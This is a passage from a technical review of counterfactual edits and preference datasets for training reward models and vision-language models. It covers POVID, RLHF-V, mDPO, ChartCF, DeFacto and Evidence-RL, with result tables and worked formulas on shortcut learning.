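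Poor edits can still lower accuracy. *Macro* (2026) reports that edits from a generator trained to produce them improved accuracy on two text-classification datasets, while edits from a weaker generator lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. Most of the evidence still comes from small classifiers. According to *COFFEQA* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models.

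### When theory favours augmentation

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares augmentation with reweighting, a simpler remedy. Its edits change the shortcut and keep the label, the reverse of what Kaushik and colleagues' workers did. For example, if one doctor sees most of a hospital's patients with a certain disease, a classifier can predict the disease from that doctor's writing style. Reweighting counts the rare combinations of doctor and disease more heavily. Augmentation rewrites each note as the other doctors would have written it.

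Feder and colleagues give an upper limit on each method's error when doctor and disease are unrelated. For reweighting, the limit includes a term that shrinks as the number of notes grows but is larger when doctor and disease are strongly associated in the training data. The matching term for augmentation doesn't depend on that association, but the limit also includes the average distance between the generated notes and the ones the doctors would have written. Adding more notes of the same quality doesn't reduce this distance. Augmentation therefore has the stronger guarantee when the association is strong and the generated notes are accurate.

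They also tested this on restaurant reviews selected so that mentioning food went with a particular rating. When that association was absent, accuracy was 64% for a classifier with no correction, 68% with reweighting and 75% with rewrites modelled on similar reviews. Asking a language model for more examples gave 62%.

### What an edit has to cost

An equal-size comparison is fair only if an edit costs as much as a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, let the price vary. Their workers flipped the answers to BoolQ's yes/no questions by adding or removing up to four words, and turned 4,000 questions into 17,000. Let r be the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question. A group of one new question and c − 1 edits costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so a budget of b new questions pays for

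b / (1 + (c − 1)r) groups.

With groups of four, a budget of 1,500 buys 1,500 questions (375 groups) at r = 1, about 2,140 at r = 0.6, and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

When an edit cost as much as a new question, data that grouped questions with their edits did about as well as all-new questions on two of three tests. Edits were the better value when they cost about 60% as much as new questions or less. At one third of the price, the researchers estimate a gain of about 10% on the BoolQ contrast set and 5% on questions from another dataset. They had paid $0.20 per edit, but the $0.60 for a new question was their guess at a typical price.

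Bowman and colleagues had professional annotators either write three new hypotheses for a premise or edit three copies of the premise. Both jobs took three to four minutes, so r is close to 1, probably because thinking of a suitable sentence takes longer than typing it. The edits weakened the shortcuts, lowering a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 57.9% to 40.4%. But the new sentences were more useful as preparation for eight other language tasks, on which RoBERTa averaged 72.2 after training on them, 69.6 after training on the edits and 67.3 after training on neither. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports that, for equal annotator time, having people label machine-made pairs didn't beat fresh writing either.

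The table shows roughly how many examples 100 hours of work would produce, using Gardner and colleagues' figure of one to three minutes per edit. It compares writing only new examples with writing groups of one new example and three edits. Each new example takes 1.2 minutes at Bowman and colleagues' rate, or 3 minutes at an assumed rate for a harder task.

| Minutes per new example | Minutes per edit | r | New examples only | Examples in groups of four |
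|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2,000 | 2,670 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 5,000 | 5,710 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 1.67 | 5,000 | 3,330 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 2.50 | 5,000 | 2,350 |

Only the first row meets the 0.6 threshold. To meet it, an edit has to take less than 1.8 minutes if a new example takes three minutes, and less than 43 seconds if a new example takes 1.2 minutes. Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers needed about four minutes per sentence. Gardner and colleagues' editors were faster, but they were researchers. If an hour of their time costs twice as much as an annotator's, the ratio in the first row doubles to 0.67, which exceeds the threshold.

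The threshold comes from one question-answering dataset and assumes that new examples can replace edits. They may not be able to replace edits to the evidence, since models trained on 500,000 ordinary inference examples did worse on edited premises than those trained on 8,300 mixed ones. A developer who wants a reward model to use evidence could make two edits to each existing example, one to the answer and one to the evidence, to form a crossed set. At one to three minutes per edit, 100 hours would produce 1,000 to 3,000 sets, or 4,000 to 12,000 preference pairs, not counting the time needed to check the labels.

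## POVID: rejected answers made by inserting errors

The edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected strengthened the link between negation words and contradictions. POVID, a preference dataset about images, has a worse version of the same problem. Every rejected answer in it is a copy of the preferred answer with errors added, and a reward model can learn to recognise these copies without using the image.

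### Three ways to make a preference pair

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, built POVID to reduce hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the image. They took 17,000 examples from the image question-and-answer dataset LLaVA-Instruct-150K and kept each original answer as the preferred one. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write the rejected answers. For descriptions, they told it to keep the main meaning but add mistakes, such as objects that often appear in similar scenes, wrong relationships between things, or wrong colours. For questions that need reasoning, they told it to give false reasoning and, where this changed the result, a wrong answer.

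One photo shows two men in a small boat, one of them watching a television. The rejected description adds fishing poles and says both men are watching the television. Nobody had to compare the two answers, because the rejected one was made by inserting errors.

In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues made pairs by removing errors instead of inserting them. Annotators corrected the false parts of answers written by a model called Muffin, and the corrected version is the preferred one. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Yu and colleagues argue that such corrections isolate the behaviour people want from superficial features that happen to go with it, such as particular words.

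*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) contains unedited answers to 82,400 instructions, drawn from a pool of 12 models, with at least four models answering each instruction. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and the answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one in each pair. This gave 399,400 pairs at a cost of $0.004 per instruction. On a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-4V also rated its own answers, which averaged 4.70 out of 5, while the next best model averaged 3.95. A scorer that could detect GPT-4V's writing style could therefore do well on this dataset.

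### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, starting each time from the open model InternVL2-8B, and tested it on held-out pairs from all three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
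| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID got every POVID test pair right but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

The amount of data doesn't explain the differences. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, almost the same as one trained on all 79,000 (79.3%). The model trained on POVID's 16,000 averaged 53.9%. VLFeedback has nearly five pairs per instruction, so 3,000 instructions supply about as many pairs as POVID does.

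Li and colleagues then removed the images from training, testing, or both. In this experiment, they tested each model on the dataset it was trained on.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

The POVID test has 400 questions, so the model trained and tested without images made two mistakes. The model trained with images made only about five when tested without them, so it too had learned to tell the answers apart by their text.

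For VLFeedback, some of this is legitimate, since one answer may be better written. But the two answers in a POVID or RLHF-V pair are supposed to differ only in whether they match the image. The 85.5% on RLHF-V is evidence against Yu and colleagues' view that corrections exclude superficial features.

To measure how much text shortcuts matter on unfamiliar data, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model got right and pairs that it got wrong. In all six tests, the model trained with images was less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, by 14.2 to 57.5 points and by 39.5 on average. They call this gap shortcut-failure degradation. Part of the gap is probably unrelated to shortcuts, since two models with the same starting point and training pairs tend to get the same test pairs wrong. Splitting the test sets by the errors of a second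 image-trained model would show how large that part is.

### The cue in the rejected answers

Answer length may be a shortcut for reward models trained on POVID. The preferred answer is longer in only 31.5% of its pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would be right up to 68.5% of the time. In VLFeedback and RLHF-V, the preferred answer is longer in 59.8% and 67.8% of pairs, respectively.

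Li and colleagues discarded test pairs until the preferred answer was longer exactly as often as the rejected one. A model that relied only on length would have dropped to 50% accuracy, but the text-only models lost only a little, so they had learned other cues as well. The training pairs were not balanced in this way, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would learn from data balanced for length.

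Li and colleagues noticed that POVID's rejected answers often include description the question didn't ask for. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is whether a person is standing next to water, and the rejected answer says no and goes on to mention a vast snowy field. A model can learn to associate such extra description with wrong answers. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded two answers to test this, both the standard model and the text-only model gave the wrong answer the higher score. They show only one such case, so it is unclear how much of the 99.5% comes from this cue.

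The instructions given to GPT-4V may have created another cue. They suggest adding objects that are common in similar scenes, so the false details are likely to be typical, such as fishing poles in a boat. True details can be odd, like the television. A text-only scorer could learn to give lower scores to answers with typical details.

### Edits that all run one way

With the score split into its three parts, the margin on a POVID pair is

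b(original) − b(edited) + c(image, original) − c(image, edited).

The original text is always the preferred answer, so raising b for original text and lowering it for edited text reduces the loss on every pair. In a crossed set, b cancels because each text is preferred once and rejected once. Smaller edits leave fewer differences between the two texts, but any difference that remains still predicts the same label.

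When the text part is this accurate, c gets little training signal, as in the dog example. At 99.5% accuracy, the average force on c has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01.

In RLHF-V, the edited text is the preferred answer, so a reward model that has learned to score edited text lower should rank RLHF-V's pairs backwards. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues found this pattern in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) with reward models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is older than InternVL2. The model trained on POVID scored 99% on POVID and 24% on RLHF-V, and the model trained on RLHF-V scored 86% on RLHF-V and 12% on POVID. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to recognise which text was the original. The corresponding cross-dataset results for InternVL2-8B were 47.8% and 75.0%, so the direction of the edits explains less of that model's results.

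Amirloo and colleagues also trained a reward model, starting from LLaVA-1.6-7B, on POVID and RLHF-V together. It scored 97% on POVID and 68% on RLHF-V, but only 63% on VLFeedback, up from 59% with POVID alone. Mixing the datasets doesn't cancel b, because GPT-4V made the edits in POVID and people made those in RLHF-V. A text-only scorer can give GPT-4V's edits lower scores and still favour the human ones.

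Mirrored pairs would cancel it. Suppose POVID also had a photo in which the men do have fishing poles and are both watching the television. The description rejected for the first photo would be preferred for the second, as in a crossed set. None of the three datasets contains mirrored pairs, so this is a prediction from the algebra, not an experimental result. Mirrored pairs would also take a lot of work to make, since each of POVID's 16,000 training pairs would need another image that matches every error in the rejected answer.

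A cheaper option would be to have GPT-4V rewrite both answers and keep one of them true. A scorer could then no longer use GPT-4V's style to tell the answers apart, but it could still use any kind of detail that GPT-4V adds only to wrong answers.

One-way edits can still be useful for DPO. When Zhou and colleagues applied DPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B with the edited answers, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 39.6%. Amirloo and colleagues also found that DPO on POVID reduced hallucination, but reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on POVID made the generator's answers collapse. Training was stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback. DPO and reinforcement learning probably differ on POVID because DPO directly makes particular false details less probable, while in reinforcement learning the reward model has to score whatever the generator writes,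 including text unlike either answer in a POVID pair.

### Reweighting the pairs

Li and colleagues' own remedy keeps the data and changes how much each pair counts. They train two copies of the same starting model side by side. The main model receives the images and its text-only twin doesn't. If L is the main model's Bradley–Terry loss on a pair and Lt is the twin's, the pair's weight is

weight = Lt / (L + Lt),

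and the main model trains on weight × L. The weight counts as a constant when the gradients are calculated. Developers can discard the twin after training, so scoring an answer costs no more than before.

The formula has the same form as one used for image classifiers in *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). That paper's biased network receives the full input, but its loss gives more weight to examples that are easy to learn. *DynaCF* (2026), a similar method for text-only reward models, has not yet been tried on images.

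The table works through the formula for four made-up pairs.

| Twin's margin | Main model's margin | Lt | L | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

In the top two rows the main model has the same margin, but the pair that the twin gets wrong counts more than six times as much. The bottom two rows show that the weight is one half whenever the losses are equal, even if both models are wrong. A main model that copies its twin exactly would therefore train as usual with every weight halved, so the weights matter only when the two models differ.

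The method also needs pairs that the twin gets wrong, and POVID has very few. If the twin is right on 99.5% of the training pairs, it is wrong on only about 80 of them. Much of the benefit on POVID may therefore come early in training, before the twin has learned the shortcut.

Nam and colleagues tested their method at the same level of imbalance, on images of digits whose colour predicted the digit in 99.5% of the training examples. Accuracy on images where colour was uninformative rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. When colour predicted the digit in 95% of the training examples, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.4%. Reweighting helped in both cases but did not make up for the missing counterexamples.

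For InternVL2-8B, reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones from 91.4% to 90.2%. The 2B and 4B versions gained less on unfamiliar data, at 6.4 and 6.8 points.

Li and colleagues also tested the reward models in best-of-64 sampling. InternVL2-8B generated the answers, and GPT-4o graded the ones the reward models selected. MM-Vet covers skills such as recognition, reading text in images and general knowledge; LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness; and MMHal-V measures faithfulness to the image. Higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

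| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine scores, most of all where selecting answers with the standard reward model had lowered them. Selection with the standard POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6, and selection with the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9. Reweighting raised both scores slightly above their values without selection. But the choice of dataset usually mattered more than reweighting. The standard VLFeedback model beat the reweighted POVID and RLHF-V models in five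 of six comparisons and came within 0.01 in the sixth.

### Whether the data could be cleaned

Li and colleagues chose reweighting because they consider it impractical to remove the shortcuts from the data. They argue that even large, varied datasets contain many shortcuts, and that people may be unable to spot some of them.

Cleaning can work when the cues are known. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model has to choose between a true caption for an image and a slightly altered false one. Programs had altered the captions, and many of the results were odd ("olives and grapes inside a plate") or ungrammatical. Two models without access to the images, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, beat the best of 17 image-and-text models on nine of ten tasks.

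Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural false captions and checked by hand that they were false. They then scored every caption with one model for plausibility and another for grammar, calculated the gap between the true and false captions on each score, and discarded examples until each pair of gaps was as common as the same pair with the signs reversed. In the remaining 7,512 examples, neither score predicts which caption is true. Other cues could remain, because the procedure balances only what those two models measure.

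The same procedure would leave only about 160 of POVID's 16,000 training pairs. The text-only twin scores the rejected answer higher in about 80 pairs, so balancing the dataset would mean keeping only about 80 of the others. Li and colleagues are right that filtering is impractical for a dataset like this, but their argument doesn't rule out making the edits differently from the start.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made most of their rejected captions with simple text edits. In their example, a program changes a red fence to a blue one, which leaves the author, style and length the same. A single processor core made 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. They trained only a small scoring layer on a frozen model, using either 15,000 of these pairs or 15,000 from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. Training on the edited pairs gave higher accuracy than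 training on the curated ones, by 3 to 4 points on one reward-model benchmark and 2 to 5 on another. That advantage may be specific to frozen models, since training the whole model on the curated pairs raised its accuracy by 11 points.

They avoided having a model write the rejected captions because of a result they prove under simplifying assumptions. The score that minimises the loss is, up to a scale factor and a constant,

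log(probability of the text among originals / probability of the text among rejected captions).

Any difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including style, affects the score. A scoring layer trained to prefer human captions over a model's captions for the same images got only 36% right on one of the benchmarks, well below chance. POVID's pairs have this weakness because GPT-4V wrote all the rejected answers.

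Single-word edits remove most of the differences in style, but the edited answer is always the rejected one. If blue fences are rarer than red ones in ordinary captions, a text-only scorer can give "blue fence" a lower score without the image. Li, Fan and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings, and every one reached at least 99.5% on pairs of the same kind as the training data. POVID's text-only model also reached 99.5%, so a score that high can't show that the scoring layer uses the image. Running a text-only baseline on the same pairs would show whether it does.

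## Changing the image under a fixed answer: mDPO and later methods

POVID changes only the answer and keeps the image fixed, so the text of the answers reveals the labels. Keeping the answer and changing the image removes that cue, because the text part b then cancels. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added these same-text pairs to DPO. Its method, mDPO, trains the model that answers questions about images, not a reward model. Most of its successors do the same, though MJ1 trains a judge.

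### The reward inside DPO

DPO can do without a reward model because it calculates a reward from the answering model's own probabilities:

reward = β × log(P(answer) / Pref(answer)) + Z.

P(answer) is the probability that the model in training gives an answer for a particular image and question. Pref(answer) is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives the same answer. The constant β controls how far the model in training may move away from the reference model, and Z depends on the image and question but not on the answer. An answer's reward therefore goes up when training makes it more probable than it was at the start.

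Two answers to the same question about the same image share Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and DPO minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, if training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the rewards are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13.

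The loss is the same however the model reaches that margin. The model could make "two dogs" more probable only for the photo of two dogs, or for every photo.

### Training without the images

To test how much the images mattered, Wang and colleagues took 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset of answers from 12 models. They used DPO to train Bunny-3B, a small open model, on these pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. Both versions were given images during testing, and both scored about the same on MMHalBench, a hallucination test on which GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without images may have done slightly better.

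This evidence is weaker than it sounds because DPO with images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to lose. The result shows that the images contributed almost nothing to that gain, but it doesn't show that Bunny had stopped using images when it answered.

### The image loss and the anchor

mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss, with equal weight:

image loss = −log σ(reward with the original image − reward with a damaged image)

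anchor loss = −log σ(reward with the original image − δ).

All of these rewards are for the preferred answer and omit Z. The damaged image is a random crop of the original. As in any pair with the same text, getting better at guessing the answer from the question alone raises both rewards equally, so it can't bring the image loss below log 2.

The anchor deals with a different problem, which is that DPO constrains only the difference between two rewards, so a model can make the preferred answer less probable as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in training. They set δ to 0, so the anchor pushes the preferred answer's probability above its starting value.

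The table shows their main results. The hallucination column gives the percentage of responses on Object HalBench that mention an object that isn't in the image. Coverage, measured on a test called AMBER, is the percentage of the objects in an image that the model's description mentions.

| Model | Training | MMHalBench | Hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 2.11 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
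| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

mDPO beat DPO on hallucination for both models, but coverage fell by 6.7 points for Bunny and 2.7 for LLaVA. Wang and colleagues call the decrease minor. A model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. It can't all come from that, because the share of mentioned objects that were absent also fell, from 7.9% to 4.9% for Bunny and from 6.5% to 4.4% for LLaVA.

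Bunny's gain on MMHalBench is also uneven. The test has 12 questions of each of eight types. Bunny became much better at rejecting false premises about the image. Its score on questions with such premises rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO, which accounts for about half of the overall gain. On questions about attributes such as colour, the score was 3.92 before any preference training, 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO, so there is no sign that Bunny became better at reading attributes.

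### Which part of mDPO helped

The next table removes parts of mDPO or changes the worse image. All the results are for Bunny.

| Training | MMHalBench | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image loss | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO, 0–20% crop | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| mDPO, 20–50% crop | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| mDPO, mildly altered copy | 2.82 | 32.3 |
| mDPO, random other image | 2.81 | 40.7 |

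The anchor alone added 0.08 points on MMHalBench and the image loss alone added 0.22, but together they added 0.68. The anchor may stop the model from lowering the image loss by making the preferred answer less probable for both images, but more so for the crop. Extra anchors that pushed down the reward of the rejected answer or the damaged image brought no clear improvement.

Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether "0–20%" is the part of the image they keep or the part they cut away. They say the crop works because it resembles the original but has too little visual information, which suggests that 0–20% is the part they keep. Using a random image from elsewhere in the data gave most of the gain on MMHalBench but little of the gain on Object HalBench, so similarity to the original seems to matter more for describing objects.

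### Spotting the damage

In mDPO's same-text pairs, the original image is always preferred to the crop, so a model can lower the image loss by learning to recognise crops, without checking whether the answer fits the original. POVID has the same weakness with the roles of text and image swapped.

This would be especially easy for a reward model. It could subtract two points from every answer that comes with a crop, which changes only *a*, the part of the score that depends on the image alone. A model trained with DPO can't do exactly this, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to 1 and so can't all fall. But the answers in a training set are a tiny fraction of all possible text, so the model can make everything that resembles them less probable for a crop and move that probability to something else, such as a refusal.

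Bunny's gains can't come only from recognising crops, because the tests use intact images and removing the image loss lowered the score from 2.96 to 2.36. But crops teach the model only that an answer needs some image to support it, not how to tell a photo of two dogs from one of three.

One way to remove the damage cue is to use intact photos as the worse images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, used three for each answer. If r0 is the reward with the right image and r1, r2 and r3 are the rewards with the others, their image loss is

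−log(e^r0 / (e^r0 + e^r1 + e^r2 + e^r3)).

With a single worse image, this becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. The worse images came from COCO, a large photo collection. To select them, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, first converted each photo and prompt into numbers. A second network then broke the differences between the right photo and each candidate into a small number of factors. The selection favoured candidates with large or unusual differences and avoided picking three that differed in the same way.

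The table compares this with other methods, all trained on RLHF-V. Each pair of figures shows the hallucination rate on MMHalBench (lower is better), then accuracy on HallusionBench, both in percent.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 / 47.7 | 18.1 / 70.5 |
| DPO | 37.5 / 55.6 | 11.5 / 69.9 |
| mDPO | 49.8 / 47.3 | 14.9 / 67.4 |
| Three random photos | 36.5 / 55.9 | 16.7 / 70.2 |
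| Three selected photos | 32.3 / 57.5 | 11.5 / 71.2 |

In this comparison mDPO did worse than plain DPO, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. But Li, Wang and colleagues describe mDPO's worse image as generated by a diffusion model rather than cropped, so they may have tested a different version. The training data also differed.

Selected photos did better than random ones, but the advantage over DPO was modest, and for Qwen the hallucination rates were equal. Replacing one or two of the selected photos with damaged ones, or choosing the three most similar photos, raised Qwen's hallucination rate by only one or two points, which is one or two questions out of 96. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about which kind of worse image works best. A fruit cake and a sandwich also differ so much that a model can tell from the general subject which photo goes with the answer.

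### Charts that make another answer true

A closer test of whether a model reads an image is to edit the image so that a different answer becomes right. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with charts in *Learning More from Less*. Their method, ChartCF, prompts GPT-5 to edit only the parts of the chart's plotting code that determine the answer, and to write the new answer. In their example, the question is "Which bar is higher?" and the edit shortens bar A, so the answer changes from A to B.

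Editing 10,512 charts produced 10,428 usable pairs. The editing and later filtering cost $427 in total, or about four cents a pair. Annotators checked 100 pairs and found that 98 met the requirements. The edits are far cheaper than the human revisions that Kaushik and colleagues paid for, but the method needs the code behind each image, which photos don't have.

ChartCF trains the answering model on two pairs for each edit. In the first, the original answer must score higher than the new one when both are paired with the original chart. In the second, the original answer must score higher with the original chart than with the edited one. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in percent, on two sets of questions about real charts. Ordinary fine-tuning means training the model to reproduce the right answer to each question.

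| Training | CharXiv | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 4,000 original charts | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuning, those charts and their 4,000 edits | 65.1 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 300,000 ordinary examples | 67.4 | 85.3 |
| ChartCF, fixed-chart pairs only | 66.7 | 84.6 |
| ChartCF, fixed-answer pairs only | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| ChartCF, both | 68.9 | 87.0 |

The third row and the last use the same 8,000 charts and answers. Training on them as pairs gave 3.9 points more on CharXiv and 1.8 more on ChartQA than training on them one at a time. Adding the edited charts as ordinary examples did little, so the benefit came from the comparison within pairs. The experiment can't show whether minimal pairs were necessary, because it has no DPO model trained on 4,000 ordinary preference pairs.

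The gains were smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rose from 73.6% to 75.4% on CharXiv and fell from 85.4% to 85.2% on ChartQA.

### How small the edit should be

Bao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate how similar each edited chart was to its original, and kept the 40% of pairs rated least similar. In a separate test, they trained one model on the less similar half of the 10,000 pairs and another on the more similar half. The first scored 69.3% on CharXiv, while the second scored 61.8%, barely above the untrained model's 61.4%.

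Bao and colleagues conclude that very subtle edits act as noise. This may be because they froze the image encoder, the part of the model that turns images into numbers, and trained only the language part. If the frozen encoder represents two charts almost identically, the language part can't learn to tell them apart. A model with a trainable encoder might learn more from subtle edits.

However, accuracy after training on all 10,000 pairs fell from 67.1% to 64.6% when GPT-5 made larger edits that also changed things that didn't affect the answer, such as colours and unrelated data points. The useful edits were easy to see and changed only what the answer depended on, which is direct evidence for minimal pairs.

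Bao and colleagues did not train a model on cropped charts, so whether edits work better than crops is still an open question. They applied mDPO's three losses to the edited charts and got 68.1% on CharXiv and 87.3% on ChartQA. These scores are close to those without the anchor, so the anchor made little difference here, although it had helped Bunny a good deal.

ChartCF's edits remove the damage cue, but the originals are still always preferred. ChartCF uses only two of the four pairs in a crossed set, the one where the original chart is preferred and the one where the original answer is. GPT-5 wrote only the rejected answers and edited only the rejected charts, so a model could still learn to recognise GPT-5's work. Adding the other two pairs, in which the edited chart and its new answer are preferred, would cancel the cues from both GPT-5's writing and its edits.

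One of their comparisons comes close to testing this. A loss called S-VCO favours the original chart under the original answer, and a symmetric term favours the edited chart under its own answer. With the symmetric term, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 69.3% on CharXiv and from 86.0% to 86.4% on ChartQA. The gains are in the expected direction but small. Both test sets contain ordinary charts, where a habit of favouring unedited charts would do little harm, so pairs of edited charts would be a better test.

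### Hiding the evidence and rewarding "unknown"

Even a model that needs the image may rely on the wrong part of it. In Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, the model has to find the region that supports its answer, and to answer "unknown" when that region is hidden. DeFacto trains the answering model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 images, each in three versions:

1. The original image, for which the model should give the correct answer.
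2. A copy with the supporting region masked, for which it should answer "unknown".
3. A copy with irrelevant regions masked, for which it should again give the correct answer.

The third version deals with the damage shortcut. Without it, a model could answer "unknown" whenever it saw a mask.

Software marked the regions in the training data without human annotation. Qwen2.5-VL first listed what each question referred to, such as the man and his shirt for "What does his shirt say?" An object detector then found these in the image. Any other possible objects or pieces of text that the software had picked out counted as irrelevant.

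Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the evidence is visible, a correct answer receives a reward and "unknown" receives a penalty. When the evidence is hidden, "unknown" receives a reward and any other answer receives a penalty, which is larger if the answer is correct, because the model must have guessed it. Responses also receive rewards for following the required format and for marking the right region.

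The table gives accuracy in percent. VSR asks about the positions of objects, and DocVQA is about scanned documents.

| Training | VQA v2 | VSR | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 63.6 | 92.0 |
| Fine-tuning, original images | 61.2 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all three versions | 66.5 | 53.7 | 84.3 |
| GRPO, correct answers and format only | 70.4 | 58.4 | 85.4 |
| DeFacto, all rewards | 72.1 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

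DeFacto scored 2 points higher than the untrained model on DocVQA, 5.1 higher on VQA v2 and 7.4 higher on VSR. Xu and colleagues point to the 32-point gain on DocVQA from adding the masked images to fine-tuning, but that gain mostly made up for the 40 points the model had lost when fine-tuned on the original images.

Between the last two rows, the full method adds both the rewards for "unknown" and the reward for marking the right region, so the 12.6-point gain on VSR could come from either. Training with only one of them would separate their effects.

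Xu and colleagues also built a test of 1,500 questions for which people marked the image regions that supported the answer. With those regions masked, DeFacto answered "unknown" 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT and 33.1% for DeepEyes, two other models trained to point at evidence. DeFacto still gave an answer about a third of the time, even though it had been trained to answer "unknown" in this situation.

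### Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement

Another drawback of testing with masks is that a model's answer may change either because the mask hid the evidence or because any mask disturbs the model. *Evidence-RL* (2026) introduces Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement (CED), which measures the disturbance from masking itself and subtracts it. CED also trains the answering model with GRPO.

For each answer that the model samples, CED hides the region that should contain the evidence and measures how much the log-probability of that answer drops. It then does the same for three other regions of equal area. If s is the drop for the evidence region, the evidence margin is

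m = tanh((s − mean of the other drops) / (standard deviation of the other drops + ε)),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All four regions get the same kind of edit, so an answer that reacts to any edit gets no credit for it. The reward is then

correctness × ½(1 + tanh(m / 0.2)) + 0.1 × m.

The factor after "correctness" is the gate. The table works it out for four made-up answers, taking ε as negligible.

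| Answer | Drop, evidence region | Drops, other regions | m | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the evidence | 2.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reacts equally to every edit | 2.0 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Relies on the surroundings | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.96 | 0.00 |
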